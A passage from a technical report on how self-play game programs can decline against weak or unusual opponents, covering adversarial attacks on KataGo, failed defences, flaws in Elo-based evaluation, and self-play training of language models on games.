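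KataGo could prevent this by capturing the small group inside the ring in time. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The adversary began the inner group at move 20 and started to surround the ring at about move 74. KataGo could still have saved the ring until move 189, with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

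The ring shape itself seems to cause the error. The researchers compared pairs of positions in which changing the colour of one or two stones broke the ring but barely changed the score or the best moves. Many KataGo checkpoints evaluated the two positions very differently. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, suggests that the network counts liberties by passing information along a group. In a ring, that information comes back round, so the network may count the same liberties several times and evaluate the ring as safe.

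### Who beats whom

The adversary won nearly every game against KataGo at settings the researchers estimate are well above human level. KataGo becomes superhuman at roughly 128 simulations per move.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, but a single move with 10 million simulations takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The researchers also tested KataGo on five positions from games it had lost with a million simulations per move, each taken from the last point where it could still have won. Even with a billion simulations, it chose a losing move in all five.

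The adversary's results against people were very different. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It then played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is a beginner's rank. The results form a triangle:

| Winner | Loser | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | KataGo | 973 wins in 1,000 games at 4,096 simulations per move |
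| KataGo | Human amateurs | Estimated strength above the best professionals |
| Human amateurs | Adversary | A novice's two wins and the rank of about 17 kyu |

No single rating can describe the adversary. Under the Elo formula, its score against KataGo would put it about 620 points above a superhuman program. This result is non-transitive even though it involves one of the strongest players in the game, and cycles are supposed to be rare at that level.

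The adversary did much worse against two other superhuman Go programs it had not trained against. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted KataGo's moves, so its plans often relied on replies that the actual opponent didn't make.

A human can adapt the adversary's method to each opponent. A Go expert among the researchers learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. The expert won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on the public server, and won again after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would be almost certain to beat anyone. The expert also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 simulations per move, and other people have since used the method against ELF OpenGo and two further programs, FineArt and Sai. The other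 programs therefore share the weakness, and the adversary had low win rates against them mostly because it had adapted so closely to KataGo.

### Whether a specialist counts as a weak opponent

An obvious objection is that this adversary is very different from an ordinary weak player. It practised for a million games against one frozen program and used that program's network to plan its moves. People had used KataGo since 2019, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. On this view, the experiment measures KataGo's worst case and is weak evidence of how it performs against beginners.

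Although it beats KataGo, the adversary is generally weak at Go. It makes poor moves from the start and falls far behind before the capture. Its low rank may be partly because its search modeled humans as playing like KataGo. But the researchers doubt that a better model of humans would have helped much, because the adversary also did poorly against some versions of KataGo.

This reply shows that the programs have a blind spot, but not that they do worse against ordinary weak players, who rarely surround a large ring by accident. It is also unclear how much skill a human needs to carry out the attack. The player must surround the ring and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. The researcher who repeated the attack was an expert, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* does not test whether beginners can learn it.

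### Three attempts at a defence

Training KataGo on more rings stopped the original adversary but not a retrained one, which suggests that the rarity of rings in self-play was not the only problem. KataGo's developers began this training in December 2022. Wu added positions by hand, including sets in which the same ring had different numbers of liberties. At first, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from these positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 400 test games against a new KataGo network with search. After further training against the improved networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move, still by capturing rings.

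Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later KataGo networks and tried two others. For one of these, they ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

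The other defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans with 32,768 simulations per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

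Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against each defended program. They report the following win rates and training compute in the longer version of their paper (2024). The last column gives the adversary's training compute, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the defended program's.

| Defended program | Simulations per move | New adversary won | Adversary's compute |
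|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with chosen positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| The same network | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo with chosen positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| The same network | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| The same network | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Rows for the same network come from different adversaries, except those for the May 2024 network. The transformer's figure is high because its training was short and its adversary was trained starting from the original one, which had already used about four times as much compute. The extra training needed to beat the transformer used less compute than the transformer's own training.

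The 91% in the first row comes from a different kind of attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

Each defence worked well against attacks the program had already faced. After KataGo's developers added positions from two of the new attacks, one attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the other's from 91% to zero. The nine-round program showed no sign of forgetting, since it beat all the earlier adversaries as well as the most recent one. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to a store of training games large enough to include every previous round.

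New variations on the ring still beat the network. Humans find the variations similar and about equally easy to stop, but training the network on some of them didn't reliably help it stop others. The defence did make the network harder to beat. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096, and further training brought little improvement.

The nine rounds of training against weak specialists improved KataGo's results against them but made it weaker against a strong opponent. The original KataGo network won 66% of its games against the defended network at 4,096 simulations per move, a difference of about 115 Elo points.

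### Self-play as a possible common cause

Wu had suggested that convolutional networks might be responsible, because they could learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that rule might fail on large groups. The transformer's results count against this explanation. It learned only from its own self-play games, yet it misjudged rings even on an 11×11 board, and the original adversary, without extra training, won 2.5% of games against it.

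With convolutional networks largely ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely common cause. A system may explore too little if it plays only against an opponent that matches its strength and way of choosing moves. Both sides can then settle on a method of judging groups that works in their own games but fails on rings. A system doesn't learn to defend a ring if its opponent doesn't know how to attack one.

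This explains why the weakness could survive tens of millions of games, but the experiments don't isolate self-play as the cause. The programs also all use deep neural networks, which Tseng and colleagues mention as another possible cause. The failed defences give this alternative some support, because KataGo remained vulnerable even after training on many games that contained rings. If practice with one ring doesn't teach the network to handle another, a lack of practice can't be the whole explanation. A better test would be to attack an equally strong Go program that had learned by a different method, such as training against a varied population of opponents.

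### Whether the weakness grew as KataGo improved

By the definition used here, KataGo got worse against one weak opponent as it improved. The final ring-capturing adversary beat both the 2022 network and a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, but it did poorly against a very early checkpoint with a much smaller network. However, the adversary had finished its training against the 2022 network, so it had adapted to that network's mistakes. KataGo improved against an earlier version of the adversary, which was trained against the very early checkpoint and beat it but did poorly against the two later ones.

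An adversary's failure against a checkpoint doesn't show that the checkpoint is safe. For much of its training, the adversary that exploited passing won over 90% of its games against both the quarter-way checkpoint and the 2022 network. As it continued to train against the 2022 network, its win rate against the quarter-way checkpoint fell to about 22%. That checkpoint was frozen and kept all its weaknesses, so the drop came from changes in the adversary.

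The attack that got KataGo to give away two stones raised a similar question, because it worked mainly against recent networks. Tseng and colleagues report that Wu then examined older KataGo networks and found that they misjudged the same positions. The weakness therefore probably predated the recent networks, and the adversary had learned how to reach it against one particular network.

A fairer test would be to train a new adversary against each checkpoint and compare how much training each one needs to reach the same win rate. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports a limited version of this, with one adversary trained against the quarter-way checkpoint and another against the 2022 network. Each did better against its own target, which shows that both checkpoints had weaknesses but not which was easier to exploit. Even a full comparison would give only an upper limit on the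 training needed to exploit each checkpoint, since a better method might find a weakness sooner.

Timbers and colleagues ran into this problem in chess. Their method learned to beat an AlphaZero checkpoint saved after 50,000 training steps but failed against checkpoints saved after 100,000 or more. The later checkpoints may have been harder to exploit, or the attacking program may have missed a weakness because it started from scratch and never won a game against them, which left it no wins to learn from.

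Opponents that don't learn avoid some of these difficulties. The KataGo researchers wrote several simple programs, including one that plays random legal moves and one that plays random moves as close to the edge as possible. Without search, the quarter-way checkpoint lost every game to both. The 2022 network did much better. The edge player, its most successful opponent, won 45% of games when KataGo played Black. Both checkpoints were much harder to beat with four or more simulations per move. This comparison suggests that KataGo improved against very weak opponents, though it covers only two checkpoints and mostly concerns the problem with passing.

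There are also two reasons to suspect that KataGo lost some protection during training. The first comes from a Go expert's reading of sample games. When the very early checkpoint was far ahead, it often made unnecessary defensive moves, and some of them happened to save the group that the adversary was trying to capture. Tseng and colleagues describe the same pattern in human beginners, who waste moves by rushing to capture stones that can't escape, but also remove stones that an adversary might use later. Players lose this accidental protection as they learn which moves are unnecessary. If the same thing happened to KataGo, playing more efficiently made it more vulnerable to the attack.

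The second is Timbers and colleagues' guess about why their AlphaZero misjudged boards that were almost full. They think it met such boards only at the very start of self-play and later forgot that these positions led to a loss. If so, its judgment of them got worse during training, but Timbers and colleagues did not check whether earlier checkpoints had judged them correctly.

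## Why a fixed pool of opponents can miss the decline

Developers rarely train an adversary against every checkpoint. They usually test each new checkpoint against a fixed pool of opponents and summarise the results as an average score or a rating. This summary can improve steadily while the system gets worse against some of the weak opponents in the pool, and the pool may not include the weak opponents the system struggles with most.

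### Averages

Suppose a pool contains four strong opponents and six weak ones. From one checkpoint to the next, the system gains 8 percentage points against each strong opponent and loses 3 against each weak one. The average score changes by

(4 × 8 − 6 × 3) / 10 = +1.4 points

The average rises even though the system got worse against most of the pool. Improvement against strong opponents can easily outweigh a decline against weak ones, because a system that scores 50% against strong opponents has much more room to gain than it does against opponents it already beats 95% of the time. Reporting separate averages for strong and weak opponents would reveal the decline in this example, but not if the system got better against some weak opponents and worse against others.

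### Scores close to 100%

A fall from 98% to 95% looks small. Under the Elo formula, however, the system's lead over that opponent shrinks by

400 log₁₀(0.98/0.02) − 400 log₁₀(0.95/0.05) = 676.1 − 511.5 ≈ 165 points

Between closely matched players, a change of 165 points would lower a score from 72% to 50%, which few testers would overlook.

The fall from 98% to 95% is also hard to distinguish from chance. The number of games each checkpoint needs is approximately

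n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 0.03² ≈ 585

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The second bracket adds the variances of a single game at the two checkpoints, assuming no draws. If every dropped point came from draws, the variances would be smaller and about 280 games would be enough.

By the same formula, detecting a drop from 72% to 50% takes only about 73 games per checkpoint. A tester who plays 100 games against every opponent will usually notice a 165-point drop against an equally strong opponent, but has only about a 20% chance of noticing the same drop against a much weaker one.

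Testing many opponents can also produce false signs of decline. With ten opponents and 21 checkpoints, there are 200 comparisons between consecutive checkpoints, and about five of them would show a statistically significant fall by chance. A tester who finds a fall should check it with new games before treating it as a decline.

### Opponents missing from the pool

Playing more games won't reveal a weakness that nobody in the pool exploits. KataGo would have scored nearly perfectly against a pool of ordinary amateurs, because amateurs don't usually try to surround a large ring of stones.

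Suppose 5% of weak players have a style that beats the system. A pool of six weak players chosen at random has a 74% chance of including no one with that style. The pool would need 59 weak players to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Testers tend to use well-known programs and saved checkpoints rather than a random sample, and these opponents may all avoid the same odd positions.

The test conditions can also leave out positions that a weak opponent would create. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a common setup in which the first eight moves by each side come from a prepared list of openings. This adds variety but prevents the opponent from making a strange mistake on move three. A strong engine weakened by limiting its search may also not make a beginner's mistakes, because it still evaluates positions in its usual way.

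### What one rating leaves out

Elo ratings can be wrong even when no players beat one another in a cycle, because they also require results to be additive. This means that A's lead over C, measured in log-odds, must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) show in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that ratings can put players in the wrong order when this condition fails. The scores below are an example of the kind they describe.

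| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.95 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.05 | – |

A beats B and C, and B beats C. But if all three play one another equally often, Elo puts B about 77 points above A and predicts that A will score only 39% against B. This happens because A barely beats C, the weakest player, while B beats C easily, and Elo treats that difference as a difference in overall strength. Someone who saw only the ratings would conclude that B was the better player and wouldn't learn that A had trouble with C.

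Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, u and v, and predicting the log-odds of i beating j as

uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ

When these predictions are transitive, v can be made positive for every player. With r = u/v, the expression then becomes

vᵢvⱼ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

Here r works like a rating, and v controls how much a given rating difference affects the player's results. A player with a low v has a flat curve, like the one Laskos fitted to Leela's results in 2018. This system can therefore represent a shortfall that Elo can't. It predicted results better than Elo in several real games, including chess and StarCraft II. One pair of numbers can describe either transitive results or a cycle, but describing both takes more pairs.

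Elo also gives too much weight to opponents that are nearly identical. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A scores 55% against B, B scores 52% against C, and A scores 90% against C. Ratings fitted to these three players predict about 78% for A against C. If the pool contains ten copies of B, the prediction falls to 63%, even though A still scores 90% against C. It falls because nearly all of A's and C's games are now against B, and they do almost equally well in those games.

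Self-play checkpoints saved close together are often near-copies. If a pool contains 20 late checkpoints and two weak engines, games against the late checkpoints will largely determine the ratings, so worse results against the two engines will have little effect on them.

Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, found this dependence on the pool while training programs for five board games. In preliminary experiments, the ratings of unchanged programs shifted significantly when the researchers changed the other programs in the comparison. They used win rates against a fixed opponent as their main measure and reported Elo ratings only as a supplement. They also warned against comparing Elo ratings between papers that used different pools.

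### Ratings based on earlier selves

A rating based only on games against a system's own earlier checkpoints is even weaker evidence. These opponents are convenient because they are already available and get stronger along with the system, but they also share its training history. If no checkpoint has learned to attack a certain kind of position, games against them can't show that the latest one defends it badly.

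The problem is worse when each checkpoint plays only its immediate predecessor. In the earlier example of a cycle on top of steady progress, every checkpoint scored 0.68 against the one before, a lead of about 129 Elo points. Nine such leads add up to an apparent gain of about 1,160 points. After nine steps, however, the cycle has returned to its starting point, so a match between the latest checkpoint and the first would show a lead of only about 156 points.

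Some training programs use this kind of comparison to decide which network to keep. *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games* (Wang, Emmerich and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of AlphaZero that by default plays each new network against the previous one for 40 games and keeps the new one only if it wins more than 60% of them. A network that had forgotten how to beat a much older version could pass this test. To compare finished players, Wang and colleagues ran a separate tournament between the best players from 32 training runs and one player that moved at random. They treated the ratings from this tournament, rather than those measured during training, as the players' real strength.

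An opponent from outside the system's history can reveal a decline that comparisons with its earlier versions might miss. When Ota and colleagues removed a part of their method that keeps a program's moves varied, the program's win rate against a fixed opponent in a small version of shogi rose to 75% and then fell. They attribute the fall to unstable learning, because the program had begun to choose its moves with almost no variation. The result doesn't show that the program was still improving against stronger opponents, so it may have become worse overall.

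### Checkpoints in a badminton simulator

Finding a decline requires testing several checkpoints against fixed opponents, and two studies from 2026 did this. One of them, *ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026), trained agents by self-play in a simulation of singles badminton. An agent chooses where to intercept the shuttle, how to hit it and where to move afterwards. The opponent pool contained 30 checkpoints evenly spaced through training, so it included some very weak players as well as strong ones.

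The results form a matrix with a row for each tested checkpoint and a column for each opponent. A decline would appear as a win rate that decreases down a column, as later checkpoints play the same opponent. Ding found that later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, with exceptions that depended on the particular pair.

Each win rate comes from 200 rallies, so the margin of error is about seven percentage points near 50%. In a row of 30 results, one or two would probably fall outside that margin by chance. The exceptions are therefore more convincing as a pattern than individually. They also don't establish a decline against weak opponents in particular, since some styles may trouble players of similar strength.

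The study also compared two ways of choosing training opponents, with five runs of each. For the first 3 million steps, all agents trained mostly against recent checkpoints. Agents that kept doing this stopped improving at about that point, while agents that switched to a wider range of older opponents improved until about 5 to 6 million steps. This fits the idea that training against a narrow set of opponents causes forgetting. But the comparison used one overall rating per checkpoint, so it doesn't show how much of the later improvement came from games against weak opponents.

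### Checkpoints in a small chess project

Braun trained an AlphaZero-style chess program for 2.5 days on a machine with eight graphics cards, then tested three checkpoints from late in the project against Stockfish 13, with a fixed limit on how many positions Stockfish could examine per move. Each result in the table comes from 100 games.

| Checkpoint | Score with 64 searches per move | Score with 400 searches per move | Won / drawn / lost with 400 searches |
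|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 31.0% | 51.5% | 31 / 41 / 28 |
| 960 | 31.5% | 52.0% | 33 / 38 / 29 |
| 1020 | 33.0% | 44.0% | 26 / 36 / 38 |

With 400 searches, the score fell by 7.5 percentage points between checkpoints 900 and 1020. The variance of a single game was about 0.147 for the earlier checkpoint and 0.156 for the later one, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.147/100 + 0.156/100) ≈ 0.055

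The fall is about 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in six. Combining checkpoints 900 and 960 gives a slightly stronger result, but chance would still produce it about one time in nine. The test therefore doesn't show that the program got worse. Reliably detecting a real fall of 7.5 points would take about 420 games per checkpoint.

Even a larger test with these opponents couldn't have shown a decline against weak players. With 400 searches, the program was about as strong as its Stockfish opponent. With 64 searches, it faced a different Stockfish level that was more than 100 Elo points stronger. Braun interprets the results as diminishing returns from further training.

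The tests of the project's final network give better evidence about a shortfall. At each amount of search, the network played 100 games against each of two Stockfish levels. The last column below shows the score that the Elo formula predicts against the easier level, given the network's result against the harder one.

| Searches per move | Score against harder level | Score against easier level | Predicted score against easier level |
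|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48% | 65% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 67% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 52% | 65% | 71% |
| 100,000 | 53% | 70% | 70% |

With 100 or 1,000 searches, the network scored well below the prediction. The gap is nearly three standard errors in both cases, so chance is unlikely to explain it if the ratings of the Stockfish levels are correct. But those ratings come from a published curve, and an error in the curve could also produce the gap. Braun notes that the matches can't distinguish such an error from the effects of draws or particular matchups.

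The gap disappears with 100,000 searches, which fits the earlier evidence that a weak search can flatten an engine's curve. But in these tests the Stockfish levels changed along with the amount of search. The easier levels were also only 130 to 260 Elo points below the harder ones, so the results don't show how the network would do against a very weak player.

### The full matrix

The most direct improvement is to publish every checkpoint's score against every opponent, without averaging or compressing the results. Anyone can then look for falling scores against particular opponents.

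A full matrix can be practical in a simple game. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. About 2,800 saved checkpoints played 1,024 games per pair, or about 700 million games in total. The games took about 100 hours of graphics-card time, compared with 500 for training.

The same approach would take far longer in chess. Testing 50 checkpoints against ten opponents, with 600 games for each pairing, takes 300,000 games. At two minutes per game, that would take one machine more than a year. A faster approach is to play a few games in every pairing, then spend most of the remaining time on the weak opponents where the score seems to have fallen.

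Jones used the Hex results mainly to compute Elo ratings, so the method still relied on transitivity. To give the ratings a fixed reference point, the strongest networks also played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. These games show how close the best networks came to perfect play, but not how reliably they beat weak players.

A matrix of results can't show how a system would do against opponents missing from the pool. Even 700 million games between related programs may not include an unusual plan that beats them. In solved games, testers can avoid this problem by checking positions directly instead of relying on opponents to reach them.

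### The worst score against a past version

The AlphaStar researchers reported their system's lowest score against any of its earlier versions, which keeps good results against the other versions from hiding a bad one. Testing one checkpoint this way takes 60,000 games if there are 100 saved versions and 600 games against each.

With fewer games, the lowest measured score is more likely to be low by chance, as may have happened with AlphaStar. Suppose a system has a true score of 95% against each of 100 past versions, with no draws, and plays each one 100 times. Its lowest measured score will typically be about 89%, even though it has no special weakness against any version. Replaying the few worst pairings removes most of this error.

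To look for a decline against weak opponents, a tester should use only past versions of the system that are much weaker overall, and compare the current system's score against each one with earlier checkpoints' scores against the same opponent. These opponents all come from one training run, so the test still can't detect a decline against a style of play that the system never used.

### Nash averaging

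Nash averaging changes how much each opponent counts. It treats the payoff matrix as a game in which each side picks a player, and finds an equilibrium mixture of players. If there are several, it uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly. Each player's rating is its average score against that mixture. Adding copies of an opponent doesn't change the ratings, because the copies share the original's weight.

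Nash averaging can respond strongly to a blind spot but leave a system's rating unchanged after a decline in which it still wins most of its games. The first two payoff matrices in this report illustrate this. In the first, A beats everyone, so the mixture consists only of A. If A's score against the weak player C fell from 0.91 to 0.75, the mixture and A's rating would stay the same. Only C's rating would change, rising from 0.09 to 0.25 as if C had improved. In the second matrix, C beats A by 0.70 to 0.30, and C's weight in the mixture rises from zero to 36%.

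Lanctot and colleagues make the related criticism that, when the method rates agents across many tasks, it may base the ratings on a few difficult tasks and ignore the rest. They also object that it needs scores to be comparable between tasks and that its results can change a lot when the set of agents changes. The method needs no games beyond those in the matrix, but any gaps in the pool carry over to its ratings.

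### Ranking by votes

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating evaluation as an election in which each task serves as a voter. Their method ranks the agents by how well they did on each task, then combines the rankings with a voting rule. With an opponent pool, each opponent would serve as a voter, and the checkpoints would be ranked by their scores against it.

In the example at the start of this section, the later checkpoint did better against four opponents and worse against six. The earlier checkpoint wins the vote six to four, although its average score is lower. The vote shows that the later checkpoint got worse against most opponents, but it doesn't prove that the earlier one is the better player.

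Votes don't record the size of a difference, so a fall from 98.0% to 97.9% counts as much as a gain of 30 points. When the scores are close, chance can decide many votes. The result also depends on which opponents are in the pool. If the tester added three more strong opponents with the same pattern of results, the later checkpoint would win by seven to six. Lanctot and colleagues consider it an advantage that testers can decide how much each task counts, but testers must then justify their choice of opponents.

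Votes can also produce a cycle. If a third of the opponents rank three checkpoints A-B-C, another third B-C-A and the rest C-A-B, each checkpoint loses to one of the others by two votes to one. Lanctot and colleagues favour a rule called maximal lotteries, which can assign probabilities to several winners instead of picking one. Here it gives each checkpoint a probability of one third. The rule is quick to compute from the matrix, and adding near-copies of a checkpoint as candidates doesn't distort the result.

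### A newly trained opponent

Training a new opponent to beat a frozen checkpoint is the only one of these methods that searches for styles missing from the pool. Following a weakness over time this way takes a lot of computing power, because each checkpoint needs its own opponent. Training the Go adversary that learned to capture rings took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. At that rate, testing ten checkpoints would take more computing power than training the system a second time.

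As with the Go adversaries, a failed attack doesn't show that a checkpoint is safe, and a successful one is little evidence of how the checkpoint performs against ordinary weak players. A tester who trained a new opponent for every checkpoint could still miss a fall in win rate from 98% to 95% against beginners.

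## Self-play in language models

Researchers also use self-play to train language models after the models have learned from a huge amount of text. In one form, two copies of a model play a text game with a clear winner. In the other, one copy sets problems and another tries to solve them.

Both forms differ from AlphaZero's training. AlphaZero learned about bad moves almost entirely from its own early games, whereas a language model's training text probably covers many games and the mistakes people make in them. Self-play is also a short final stage of a language model's training, and it usually aims to improve reasoning outside the game. Researchers therefore mostly report scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions) and seldom test the model against weak players.

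### SPIRAL and its fixed opponents

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on simple two-player games. The main experiment used Kuhn poker, in which each player gets one of three cards and bets in a single round. The same model played both sides. On each turn it read the state of the game, wrote out its reasoning, then gave a move. The game program scored a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and training made the winner's text more likely and the loser's less likely.

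One seat often has an advantage, so SPIRAL keeps a running average b of the results R for each game and seat, and learns from the difference A:

b ← 0.95b + 0.05R

A = R − b

A win from a seat that usually wins counts for less than a win from a seat that usually loses. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 updates.

The run took 400 updates and 51,200 moves, far fewer than AlphaZero's chess training used. The model's average on eight benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning rose from 32.9% to 41.6%. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model reached 39.7%. Only the untrained model saw worked examples in its prompts, so the comparison with it is slightly uneven.

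Liu and colleagues also trained copies of the model against three fixed opponents: a program that made random legal moves, and two language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Training against the random player failed completely, mostly because of formatting errors rather than the random player's weak play. The untrained model often gave its moves in the wrong format, which lost the game at once, while the random player never did. A model that formats 60% of its moves correctly gets through five moves without an error in only 8% of games, so it has very few wins to learn from. The other two opponents sometimes made invalid moves themselves, which gave the model some early wins.

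Gemini was the best fixed opponent to train against, but the self-play model scored five percentage points higher in mathematics and three points higher in general reasoning. The next table shows how each model did against its training opponent, which for the self-play model was its own version from 16 updates earlier.

| Updates | Trained against Gemini: win rate | Self-play: win rate |
|---|---|---|
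| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu and colleagues interpret the steady results near 50% as a sign that the self-play opponent kept pace with the model. But the results would look the same if the model had forgotten how to beat much older versions of itself, because it played only a recent version. SPIRAL's main tests against outside opponents used Gemini models. The untrained model won only 21.5% of its Kuhn poker games against the weaker of these, so the tests could show progress against a stronger player but not a decline against a weak one.

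SPIRAL also shows that self-play can produce uneven skills. Three models, each trained on a different game, played one another at Pig, a dice game in which a player keeps rolling for points but loses the turn's points after rolling a 1. The model trained on poker won 91.7% of its games, and the model trained on negotiation won 1.1%. The untrained model wasn't included in this comparison, so it is unclear whether negotiation training damaged a skill or failed to teach it.

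### SCO-PAL and the random player

*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct test against a weak opponent. Its method, SCO-PAL, has a language model play each of six games 1,000 times. A move counts as good in a given position if it led to a win more than half the time, and as bad otherwise. The model first learns to imitate the good moves and then to prefer them to the bad ones.

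These labels depend on the opponent. If the opponent fails to punish a blunder in seven games out of ten, the method labels it a good move.

Zhang and colleagues compared training opponents ranging from a random player to a tree search with 1,000 simulations per move. Self-play produced the largest improvement, averaged over four test opponents. They attribute this to the training data, which contained fewer different moves and a less even mix of good and bad ones when one side was much stronger.

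The table gives the self-play model's scores against the random player and, for comparison, against GPT-4. Each score comes from about 100 games.

| Game | Random player: before | Random player: after | GPT-4: before | GPT-4: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 66.7% | 85.9% | 7.2% | 52.5% |
| Connect Four | 61.6% | 76.0% | 46.5% | 62.6% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 63.6% | 76.0% | 44.5% | 71.4% |
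| Kuhn poker | 39.1% | 35.0% | 20.9% | 45.0% |
| Liar's Dice | 39.7% | 89.0% | 20.3% | 60.0% |
| Nim | 44.0% | 59.0% | 31.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 52.4% | 70.2% | 28.4% | 54.8% |

The model improved against the random player in five of the six games. In Kuhn poker, it did slightly worse against the random player but much better against GPT-4, as one would expect if self-play weakened it against weak opponents. But the four-point drop is only about 0.6 standard errors, so chance could easily explain it. Win rate also doesn't measure how many chips change hands, so folding a bad card to save chips counts as a full loss.

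A comparison with a second model, which Zhang and colleagues trained simply to imitate the winning side in its games, is more informative. In Kuhn poker, both trained models scored 45% against GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the tree search. But against the random player, the second model scored 61% and the SCO-PAL model 35%, a difference of almost four standard errors. Results against the three stronger opponents therefore did not predict how the models would do against the weakest. The identical scores of 45% suggest that the cards decided many of these games, perhaps because the tests reused the same deals, which would make the standard errors less reliable.

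Converting the six-game averages to Elo points gives a rough check on whether the model improved less against weaker opponents. It gained about 130 points against the random player, 160 against GPT-3.5, 195 against GPT-4 and 115 against the tree search. It gained less against the random player, the weakest opponent, than against the two language models, but it gained least against the tree search, the strongest, so the gains did not consistently rise or fall with the opponent's strength.

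The model also started out very weak. It scored barely more than half against random moves, so almost any improvement in its play would help against every opponent. The ways self-play might make a system worse against weak players mostly depend on the system becoming so strong that it no longer sees their mistakes in training, and this model probably never became that strong.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the training, with the model playing against earlier versions of itself. Its overall win rate rose at first, then fell slightly in the third round. They suggest that repeated training had made its strategies less varied. They don't discuss whether the fall came from games against the random player, so this is at most evidence of a general decline.

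### GameSmith's matches before and after self-play

Training on a larger set of games might keep a model from becoming too specialised. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write 26 new games and added the three from SPIRAL. Changes to the rules, board size and notation brought the total to 336 variants. To check that each new game worked as described, the researchers had a second language model write its own version from the same rules, and they rejected the game if the two versions gave different results.

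In the first stage of training, the model imitated games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself. In the second, it trained by its own self-play. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average on 13 benchmarks rose from 45.5% to 62.5% in the first stage and to 64.9% in the second, so most of the gain came from imitation. On three other models, self-play added 0.3 to 2.8 points.

Li and colleagues also tested whether self-play improved the model's play. They tested it against a fixed opponent, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a version of the same model trained to follow instructions, on 54 game variants that had not appeared in training. For comparison, they trained another copy in the same two stages, using only SPIRAL's three games and its training method. The table shows the share of best-of-three series that each model won.

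| Type of game | GameSmith: before self-play | GameSmith: after | SPIRAL games: before self-play | SPIRAL games: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 40.1% | 40.7% | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Grid | 36.8% | 40.6% | 12.8% | 18.4% |
| Negotiation | 43.6% | 48.7% | 32.7% | 51.0% |
| All | 39.7% | 42.5% | 26.7% | 33.5% |

Every score rose, but with 702 series per model, GameSmith's overall gain is only about one standard error, while the gain for the model trained on SPIRAL's games is nearly three. The fixed opponent won most of the series, so it was stronger than both models. This test, like SPIRAL's matches against Gemini, therefore couldn't detect a decline against weak players.

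Many of the losses came from invalid play. The model trained on SPIRAL's games lost a quarter of its grid games by choosing an occupied square or writing more text than the rules allowed. If it did this equally often against every opponent, it could win at most 75% of its games against any of them. The same kind of limit applies to the randomly crashing engine described in the discussion of Leela's results.

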